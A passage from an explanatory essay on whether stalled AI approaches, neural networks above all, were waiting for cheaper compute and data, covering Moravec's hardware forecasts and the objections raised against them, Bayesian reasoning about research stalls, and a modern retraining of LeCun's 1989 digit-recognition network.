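# Dependence on Growing Compute and Data as a Sign That a Stalled Research Approach Has Promise

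## What does it mean for a research approach to be waiting for compute or data?

A research approach is waiting for compute or data when its basic method is sound but the computing power or examples it needs are still too scarce or expensive. It gives poor results for years, sometimes decades, and improves once the missing resource becomes cheap. Artificial neural networks are the best-known case. Scientists began experimenting with them in the late 1950s, lost faith in them around the end of the 1960s, returned to them in the 1980s and mostly left them again in the 1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that in 2008 the subject looked like a backwater to a graduate student at Princeton. Four years later a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have been the leading method in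 artificial intelligence ever since.

This history suggests looking for approaches that do badly today but rely on resources that are getting cheaper, but the advocate of any failing idea can claim that it only lacks a bigger computer. Three terms help in judging such claims. An input is any resource that an approach consumes, such as computing power, data or expert labour. An approach is input-limited if its method is sound but it lacks enough of some input to work well. An approach's latent promise is the chance that it will succeed once its inputs improve, however poor its results are now.

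### What a neural network consumes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps and the computer follows them. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. It consists of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted average of its inputs and passes a result to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network does. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel in an image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

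Training means finding good weights, which start out random. The programmer runs an example through the network, and an algorithm strengthens the connections that pushed towards the right answer and weakens those that pushed towards a wrong one. Each adjustment is tiny, so training repeats the step thousands, millions or trillions of times.

One of the two inputs that networks of this sort need is labelled data, meaning examples marked with the correct answer. People have to supply those answers, which takes time. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million photographs sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. She and a student calculated that the labelling would take more than 18 years with the undergraduates they had planned to hire. Using Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks cut the time to two years.

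The other input is compute, the amount of calculation available to a program or used by it. Every example has to pass through every layer, so the compute needed grows with the size of the network as well as with the number of examples. Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) describes how the physicist John Hopfield ran into this limit in 1982. His network had 30 nodes and 435 connections. He also tried 100 nodes, which by the same count means 4,950 connections, but that was too much for his computer. Large language models can now have more than a trillion parameters.

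Much of the difference came from a change in the kind of chip. An ordinary processor carries out instructions in sequence and moves data to and from memory over a single channel, which suits neural networks badly. A GPU, a graphics processor built for video games, does many simple calculations in parallel, and a neural network's arithmetic is easy to split up that way. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built the network that won in 2012, later wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the long stall happened because deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation." They had a stake in this explanation, but the size of their win is some evidence for it.

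### Four explanations for a stall

A lack of compute or data is only one reason an approach can stall. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec blamed disappointing progress across artificial intelligence on a lack of computing power, saying that machines were about a million times weaker than the human nervous system.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, suspected that the field was missing an idea. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he objected that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He thought the computers of 1976 might already suffice if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase, so a missing idea and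 a lack of compute can both be partly to blame.

A third school held that programs lacked knowledge and that people would have to write it in by hand. Lenat's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* sets out the school's Knowledge Principle, that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. Entering knowledge by hand also requires an input, expert labour, but the price of that labour does not halve every couple of years, so researchers who depend on it cannot simply wait for it to become cheaper.

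The approach may instead be wrong, meaning that no realistic amount of any resource would make it work. From the outside, this can look exactly like being early. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that unsuitable hardware has repeatedly made sound ideas look like failures, but she concedes that it is hard to tell afterwards whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

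The same approach can also stall for different reasons at different times. In the 1960s nobody knew an efficient way to train a network with several layers, and a faster computer would not have provided one. By the 1990s researchers had a method, but many still gave up on these networks.

### How long the wait should be

If too little input is the right explanation, it makes a rough prediction about time. Computing power has grown exponentially, which means that it doubles over and over in roughly equal periods. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand and twenty by about a million. Call the gap the factor by which an approach's needs exceed what is available. Then:

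wait = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A millionfold gap takes 19.9 doublings, or about 30 years at a doubling time of 18 months. That doubling time matches Moravec's price data, in which the cost of an electronic function fell tenfold every five years.

More recent measurements show a similar pace for raw speed. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years for calculations on 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Memory size and the speed of access to it grew about half as fast. Computing power per dollar also grew more slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that it doubled about every two years for GPUs used in machine learning.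 So how long an approach has to wait depends heavily on which input it lacks.

| Input that is short | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold gap | Wait for a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic functions per dollar, as Moravec measured them | 1.5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| GPU speed, 16- and 32-bit (Del Sozzo and Fleming) | 1.43 to 1.67 years | 14 to 17 years | 29 to 33 years |
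| GPU computing per dollar | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| GPU memory size and bandwidth (Del Sozzo and Fleming) | 3.29 to 3.41 years | 33 to 34 years | 66 to 68 years |

The formula is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated gap. At an 18-month doubling time, a tenfold error changes the wait by only five years. It is much more sensitive to the doubling time, where an error of a third changes the wait by a third. It also assumes a fixed budget. A laboratory that spends a thousand times more than its predecessors skips ten doublings, or 15 years of waiting, and a more efficient algorithm narrows the gap in the same way.

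Thinking Machines, a company that built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, provides a second example. In an interview for Web of Stories, one of its founders recalled that people had tried neural networks on its machine, which was "thousands of times too slow". If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 times, the formula gives 16 to 20 years. Hooker dates the machine to 1985, so the hardware should have been ready between about 2001 and 2005, but the breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012. Some of the discrepancy may come from the founder's loose recollection. But ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and an approach that needs both compute and data has to wait for whichever arrives later, so the formula's result is better read as the earliest plausible date than as a forecast.

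### What a stall proves

Suppose a sound approach would succeed with enough compute and data. Then an approach that has not succeeded is unsound or has had too little compute or data, and logic alone is not enough to tell which.

Philosophers of science know this problem from the work of Imre Lakatos. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a theory's central claims yield predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, scientists can give up either the claims or the assumptions. If the Earth circles the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Nobody could detect the shift until 1838, when telescopes and measuring techniques had become good enough. Astronomers had kept the theory anyway, and they were right. They also kept Newton's theory of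 gravity for decades, although it could explain a drift in Mercury's orbit only if there was another body near the planet. No such body existed, and Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Lakatos thought the astronomers were reasonable both times, though neither defence was better than the other while they were waiting.

A stall counts against an approach only to the extent that a sound approach would have succeeded by now. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 research approaches are sound, so the prior probability of soundness is 10%. If unsound approaches stall with probability 0.95, then 855 of the 900 unsound approaches stall.

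Suppose the sound approaches had all the input they needed and stalled with probability 0.2, through bad luck or bad management. Then 20 of the 875 stalled approaches would be sound, so an observer who sees a stall should lower the probability that the approach is sound from 10% to about 2%.

Now suppose that the sound approaches lacked the compute or data they needed, and so stall with probability 0.95, as the unsound ones do. Then 95 of the 950 stalled approaches are sound, so the chance of soundness is still 10% and the stall is no evidence either way. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the input was lacking should put the chance of soundness at about 6%.

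Even if every sound approach were certain to stall for lack of compute or data, the chance that a stalled approach is sound would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. Dependence on a scarce input can therefore keep a stall from counting against an approach, but it is not by itself a reason to believe the approach is sound. An approach with a 10% chance of being sound before anyone tried it still has about a 10% chance after a stall that its missing input explains, and one that started at 0.1% stays at about 0.1%.

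A ten per cent chance can still be enough to justify work on an approach. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working with it without necessarily accepting it. According to *After Kuhn*, a set of lecture slides on Lakatos, Laudan and Paul Feyerabend, Laudan advised pursuing the tradition with the highest current rate of progress. A stalled approach appears to fail that test, so its supporters need to show progress of some other kind, or at least good grounds for expecting it.

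### What else an approach needs

A research approach can be waiting for compute or data only if the supply of what it lacks is growing. Sutton (2019) complains in *The Bitter Lesson* that most AI researchers have worked as if the compute available to them were constant, when it grows massively over slightly more than the length of a typical project. But growth in the world's supply does not automatically reach the people who need it. Moravec (1998) estimates that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s and faster after that, yet for several decades advanced AI systems ran on computers that performed about one million instructions per second.

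The approach must also be able to use the input in the form it arrives in. Hooker reports that capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but that their performance collapses on GPUs, so cheaper GPUs do little for them. Some inputs also do not grow at a steady rate. ImageNet exists because Li's team spent two years building it while colleagues doubted that it would be useful.

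The approach also has to respond to more input. If researchers hold the method fixed and plot performance against the amount of input, the response curve should still be rising at the largest amount anyone can obtain. McCarthy challenged Moravec on this point, using Moravec's own estimates. He calculated that a computer of the day could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

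A response of this kind can raise the 10% chance that a stalled approach is sound. Suppose that 80% of the sound approaches show steady gains from more input even while their absolute results are poor, and that only 20% of the unsound ones do. Of the 950 stalled approaches, 76 sound and 171 unsound ones would show the gains, so an approach that shows them has about a 31% chance of being sound. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate that the evidence for an approach comes from its gains. The scarcity of the input only keeps the stall from counting against it.

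Finally, the approach must use the same compute or data at least as well as its rivals do. Cheaper compute is available to everyone, but approaches differ in how much they gain from it. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but the gains levelled off, while methods that relied on search or learning kept improving as machines got faster. Chess programmers who had encoded human understanding of the game could also expect faster computers, but massive search made better use of them and beat the world champion in 1997.

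Rival approaches can also fail to improve when given more data, which is informative too. In 2010 and 2011, the winners of the ImageNet contest used support vector machines, which many researchers had adopted when neural networks fell out of fashion. They had more than a million labelled images to learn from, but the 2010 winner improved only slightly on earlier work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on that. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms to handle.

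## What did Moravec argue about computing power, and how has it held up?

Hans Moravec formed his view of computing power while working on robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of images, and that his laboratory's PDP-10, a large shared computer, was far too slow to do even this in real time. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing, which he jokingly estimated at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's essay of May 1976 tried to quantify the disagreement.

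### The size of the gap in 1976

Moravec began by pointing out that octopuses, crows and dolphins all solve problems that seem to require intelligence, although octopuses and vertebrates diverged when their common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerves. He took this as a sign that intelligence need not be very hard to build. The animals closest to humans in ability have about a hundred billion neurons by his count, whereas a bee has a million.

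To compare a nervous system with a computer he needed a common unit, and he chose a simple operation on an image, such as bringing out sharp detail by subtracting from each point the average brightness around it. His estimate for human vision runs as follows:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye delivers as an image of a million points, or pixels.
- The eye handles about ten such images a second.
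- The part of the brain that processes vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it applies a thousand operations to each image.
- Ten images times a thousand operations makes 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.

On a PDP-10, a tightly written program for one such operation took at least 10 seconds on a 256-by-256 picture, or about a sixteenth of a million points. A million-point picture would therefore take 160 seconds. On these figures, the brain, at 10,000 operations a second, was 1.6 million times as fast as the computer, at 1/160 of an operation a second. Moravec then granted that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he cut the estimate for human vision roughly tenfold, to "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents".

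Moravec's figure of a thousand operations per image is the least certain step, because he inferred it from the thickness of the tissue and assumed that the deeper layers compute as intensively as the retina. The choice of programming language matters nearly as much, since he estimated that the same work in interpreted Lisp, a slower but more convenient language, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

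Moravec also made a second estimate, based only on how fast the whole system can change state. Forty billion neurons that can each switch on or off every millisecond produce 40 trillion bits a second, while a PDP-10 could produce at most about 10 million. He called the ratio about a million, though his figures give about four million. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both assume that evolution uses neurons efficiently, and both would be wrong if it doesn't.

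Moravec thought the gap in computing power could close in about ten years. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He wanted a million machines for the same money. Prices in his data fell tenfold every five years, and at that rate the missing factor of a thousand would have taken 15 years. He reached his ten-year estimate by assuming that a mass market for cheap processors would cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years.

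### Why more power should come before better theory

Moravec used powered flight as an analogy for what researchers should do about a large gap in computing power. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft, as animals show that intelligence is possible. Inventors whose engines were too weak for the weight they had to lift, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-driven machine, found the problem almost hopeless. With enough power, even a crude design gets off the ground, and engineers can then improve its aerodynamics by experimenting with it.

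Moravec thought AI researchers were working in the wrong order, spending years looking for methods efficient enough to run on their machines without evidence that such methods existed. With more computing power, he argued, they could compare several inefficient methods and use the results to improve them. He blamed the field's reluctance to do this partly on fear for its funding and partly on snobbery, since many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws of intelligence to discover.

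The comparison with flight works only if researchers already have a crude design that would work with more power. Moravec believed they did, and wrote that there were known brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, filed on 29 May 1976. This was their main disagreement, and it was why McCarthy doubted that even a billion times the power would be enough.

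McCarthy's challenge to demonstrate a slow solution to vision follows from Moravec's numbers, and he noted that a newer machine, the KL-10, would cut the 160,000 seconds per image to 32,000, or about nine hours. Moravec had no such program to run. McCarthy was right that Moravec's estimate gave the number of operations but didn't specify which ones to perform or what to do with the results.

But running slowly is a poor way to find a method that nobody has yet. Testing one design on a thousand images would have taken the KL-10 about a year, and a researcher might need to try hundreds of designs. McCarthy's test could confirm a solution somebody already had, but it doesn't address Moravec's better argument, which was that computing power lets people run the trials through which they find one.

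### The retina calculation of 1998

Twenty-two years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, could cite past results. A computer running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second) could track a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow complex grey patches, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter. He based the 10,000 MIPS estimate on programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976.

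He also replaced the old estimate of the brain's power. The retina contains circuits that detect edges and movement, and robot vision programs do similar work, so it offered a direct exchange rate between nerve tissue and instructions. A program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

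Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that this is 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. The figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

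Moravec's ratio of brain size to retina size is imprecise. He described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. His figure of 100,000 requires a retina of only 0.015 cubic centimetres. This threefold difference is small, less than two doublings of computing power, but the extrapolation from retina to brain could be off by much more. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

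Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measure of that fraction, so the check could not rule out an estimate ten times higher, which would have meant that Kasparov was using a three-hundredth.

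### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If progress follows computing power, AI should have improved steadily as computers did, but it had not. Moravec argued that general computing power had grown a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS. Better hardware had instead led to cheaper machines for more people, as the prices in his article and in *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) show.

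| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec mainly blamed a lack of money for AI researchers' limited computing power. Government funding had been generous after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, but by the 1970s AI laboratories were using ageing equipment. He also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. Chess was the visible exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. He suspected that oil exploration and intelligence work were also exceptions.

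After 1990 personal computers could hardly get cheaper, so hardware improvements made them faster instead. The computing power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

On these figures, the computing power researchers had hardly grew in the thirty years to 1990, so the results of those years are little evidence against an approach that needed far more of it. The revival of the 1990s is weaker evidence than he made it sound, though, because computing power was not the only thing that changed. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser and one of his examples, ran on about 115 MIPS in 1992, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

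### Hanson's two objections

In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, published alongside Moravec's article, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If the typical researcher's machine mattered, the field could have sped up by giving its machines to a few people and dismissing the rest. (Moravec thought this would have put the field about seven years ahead in hardware but lost it most of its funding.) If the fastest machine mattered, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had much more than 1 MIPS, and Hanson believed that some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were much faster.

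Moravec agreed that a few laboratories had owned them. He had spent a 1992 sabbatical at the company trying to fit his robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. He tried half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors spent too much time passing data to one another. Two of the 20-MIPS workstations he had on his desk would have done as well. He said that other users had the same experience and that the machines got very little use. This is one man's account of one kind of program, but it answers Hanson reasonably well, because it shows that a laboratory's fastest machine sometimes ran researchers' programs at far below its rated speed.

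Hanson's second objection was more damaging. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew. If they were right, the match between progress and hardware in Moravec's examples resulted from how researchers had chosen their fields, and there was no reason to expect the same match elsewhere.

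Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface of human thought. Most human competence is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and that larger systems would need far more data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He still thought that computing power was limiting the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

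So Hanson was right that the evidence available in 1998 could not settle the question for fields that seemed to lack knowledge, but Moravec's prediction was closer to what happened. Programs now have broad knowledge, most of it gained by training on enormous amounts of text, which required both more computing power and more data. Moravec had expected the data to come from a commercial robot industry, but most of it came from what people had written and put online.

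### Sandberg's higher estimate

Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, questioned the 100 million MIPS figure in the same peer commentary. He thought the dense three-dimensional wiring of the cortex might do much more computing in the same space than the retina, which is a flat, highly specialised sheet of tissue.

He built his own estimate from the cortex. Its 30 billion cells form about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If every column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 100 trillion links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

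Sandberg also proposed scaling by neuron count instead of volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower Moravec's estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg mistakenly concluded the opposite, that the estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Moravec had used neuron counts for his 1988 book and got 10 million MIPS.

In reply, he defended volume as the measure. He argued that evolution can grow one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should maximise useful computing per unit of tissue. He would not count signals, because only the final result matters, and a result that takes many signals in slow tissue may take few steps in a fast processor. He admitted that the retina could be misleading. It might be unusually dense because vision matters so much, or unusually sparse because it has to be transparent.

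Nobody in the exchange could show which estimate was right, but at an 18-month doubling time, a hundredfold increase in the computing requirement would delay the forecast date by only about 10 years.

### How the dates moved

Moravec's account of 2004 sets out how his expectations had changed over three decades.

| When he made the forecast | Power required, in operations a second | What would supply it | Expected date |
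|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories put in | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for the book *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

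His memory may have made the earliest forecast more cautious than it was, because in the essay of 1976 a million dollars was enough.

Most of the slip in Moravec's date, from the mid-1980s to 2030, came from a smaller assumed budget, though it can look like a repeated excuse that the approach only needs a bigger computer. Cutting the machine's price from $3 billion to $1,000 takes 21.5 doublings of computing power per dollar, and raising the requirement from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations a second takes another 6.6. At 18 months each, 28 doublings take 42 years, which moves a date in the mid-1980s to about 2027. Moravec badly misjudged how much anyone would pay, but his expectations for the hardware were reasonable. By his own figures, the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion operations a second, so the power he had wanted by about 2000 existed on time, although its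 owners used it for other things.

Moravec's predicted date stayed at about 2030 from the mid-1980s on. Between the two books, he raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold and lowered the price he assumed tenfold, so the target called for a hundred times more computing power per dollar. The date didn't move because computing had meanwhile become cheaper faster than he had projected.

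### The forecast against a computer of 2026

The $1,000 in Moravec's forecast was in 1998 money, worth about $2,230 today according to Gwern (2026) in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It has 21,760 arithmetic units, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at about 2.4 billion cycles a second. Its total of roughly 105 trillion operations a second is almost exactly the figure Moravec gave for a brain, reached about five years early. The RTX 5080, listed at $999, reaches about 56 trillion, more than five times Moravec's 1988 target. Gwern, who writes on AI and has long defended Moravec's emphasis on scale, calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". On this measure, it was if anything too cautious.

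The comparison is too favorable to the forecast, because MIPS and floating-point operations per second measure different things. Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs that also test how quickly a machine fetches data and chooses between steps. A card's peak rate counts only floating-point additions and multiplications, and is calculated as if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Real programs run slower than that, sometimes much slower, as Moravec had found on the Connection Machine. The card also needs the rest of a computer to work.

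A stricter test uses the computer's main processor, which is closer to what Moravec was measuring. A processor with 16 cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing two or three instructions per cycle, does 160,000 to 240,000 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 400 to 600 times as much computing power, or about nine doublings. The graphics card is probably the fairer comparison for the retina, since finding edges in an image is repetitive arithmetic, which such cards do well. It is unclear whether the graphics card is a fair comparison for the rest of the brain, because nobody knows how much of the brain's work has that form.

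Memory has lagged much further. Moravec estimated in 1998 that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about one byte in each, or 100 million megabytes in all. He expected cheap machines to match the brain's memory as well as its speed in the 2020s, because the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain, and that much ordinary computer memory as the brain would need would cost far more than $2,000.

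When the hardware arrived, it also did not bring the abilities Moravec had expected. In 2000 he thought that robots with 5,000 MIPS, about the power he estimated for a lizard's brain, might be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010. Personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, but the robots did not appear. In one of his 2026 questions for Moravec, Gwern still took it for granted that robots remain confined to factories while language models write, program and reason well. This is the clearest failure among Moravec's forecasts, and it came in his own field. Computing power may well have been necessary for such robots, but it was plainly not sufficient.

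### A resource and a date without a method

Moravec did not expect neural networks to be the best learners, at least for robots. In the 1998 exchange, he wrote that methods of control and learning "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior. He argued that the brain has to rely on broad, shallow arrangements of neurons because its components are so slow, and that a robot with a fast serial processor, which carries out its steps in sequence, has no such handicap. His view rested partly on a wrong guess about hardware, since much of the later growth in computing power came from GPUs rather than faster serial processors. He did think that learning would matter more as computers became more powerful. He had watched programs for reading print move from hand-built detectors at 10 MIPS to trainable ones above 100 MIPS, and he predicted that large computers at a factory would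 do the learning and copy the results into robots.

Moravec still thinks his forecast is holding. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a New York magazine profile of him, interprets the 1988 forecast as pointing to 2028 and reports him as saying that things are more or less on course. It treats a forecast about hardware as one about intelligence, although Moravec always expected the intelligence to follow soon after the hardware. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him that year, reports him admitting that he had imagined advanced AI as a set of modules whose functions people would write in code. He had not expected neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, to reach the level of the Turing test so quickly. Both reports are second-hand, but the admission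 fits what he wrote in 1998.

In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes how, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power beat the specialised vision designs he had spent months on at Oxford. He now counts Moravec's claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware among the most consequential sentences in the literature. His experience is good evidence that methods that can use more computing power tend to win. But researchers in his field already knew by 2021 which methods those were, so his experience doesn't show that Moravec's claim could have identified them earlier.

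Moravec's argument gave good reason to prefer approaches that could use a million times more computing over those that could not, but a reader who accepted it in 1976 or 1998 would not have known which of them would succeed. They included exhaustive search, statistical models of speech, neural networks and Moravec's own robot maps. Moravec, who had understood the hardware best, put his own effort into the maps.

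## Were neural networks held back by hardware and data, or by missing ideas?

The winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest blamed the long stall on a shortage of labelled data and computation, and popular histories mostly repeat their explanation. Researchers can test it by rebuilding the old networks and training them on modern machines. More data and compute should be enough to improve the networks if that was all they lacked, whereas modern methods should improve them even on the original data if they lacked ideas.

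### A network from 1989, trained again

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a digit-reading network, built at Bell Labs, that is a good subject for this test. It may have been the first practical network to learn all its weights by backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images, or three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, about 5%.

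In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network, an exercise that Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2024) adapts for students. Training took about 90 seconds on a light laptop's processor, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits. It could not match the original exactly. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and he guessed at details that the 1989 paper leaves out.

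Repeating the same training faster gives much the same network, but the speed let Karpathy try one modern technique after another on the same 7,291 images without changing the network's size.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (his copy of the 1989 network) | 23 | 4.09% |
| A modern way of scoring the network's answers | 23 | 4.38% |
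| A modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting images at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

An activation function is the rule a neuron uses to turn the weighted sum of its inputs into an output. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Together the changes cut the error by about 60% without any new images, so missing ideas did limit the 1989 network.

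More than half of that gain, though, came from shifting the images, which makes a small collection behave like a larger one but needs more training passes. Karpathy estimated that training with all the changes would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. Some of his gain from ideas therefore came from using extra compute to make up for missing data.

He then went back to the old methods and gave the network 50,000 images instead of 7,291. The error fell by about a third, to 2.74%. Adding the modern methods lowered it to 1.25%. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much training as the original run, and would have taken three months on the same workstation in 1989. Karpathy concluded that after a few such gains he would have needed a bigger computer to go further.

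On this task, the ideas of the following 33 years improved results more than seven times as much data did. However, digit recognition is an easy problem. A network with fewer than 10,000 weights can nearly solve it, which leaves little for a larger network to add.

### How scarce data shaped the design

The Bell Labs group knew they were short of data and designed their network to need less of it. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) explained in a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, that a network with a separate weight for every connection would have far too many weights to learn correctly from the available examples. They therefore made each neuron look at a small patch of the image and made neurons at different positions share the same weights, since a detector that is useful in one corner is probably useful in another. Their network, of a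 type called convolutional, had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, a quarter as many as an earlier version.

Nine years later LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, gave the approximate rule behind this choice:

test error − training error = k × (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the network's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can represent), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. A network with high capacity and few examples memorizes the examples and fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers can close the gap by lowering h or raising P. In 1989 they could do little to raise P, so they lowered h.

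The data also had flaws that no network could fix. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of their network's errors to digits that the Postal Service's contractors had badly separated from the rest of the zip code, and another quarter to wrong labels. Still, they reported that the method scaled far better than results on small artificial problems had suggested, which was an early sign that more data and computing power would improve it.

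By 1998 the group's system was reading several million cheques a day, and LeCun and colleagues credited three changes over the previous decade: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and better learning methods. They didn't estimate how much each had contributed. Researchers got poor results when they turned to larger and more complicated images.

### Graphics cards and a plain network

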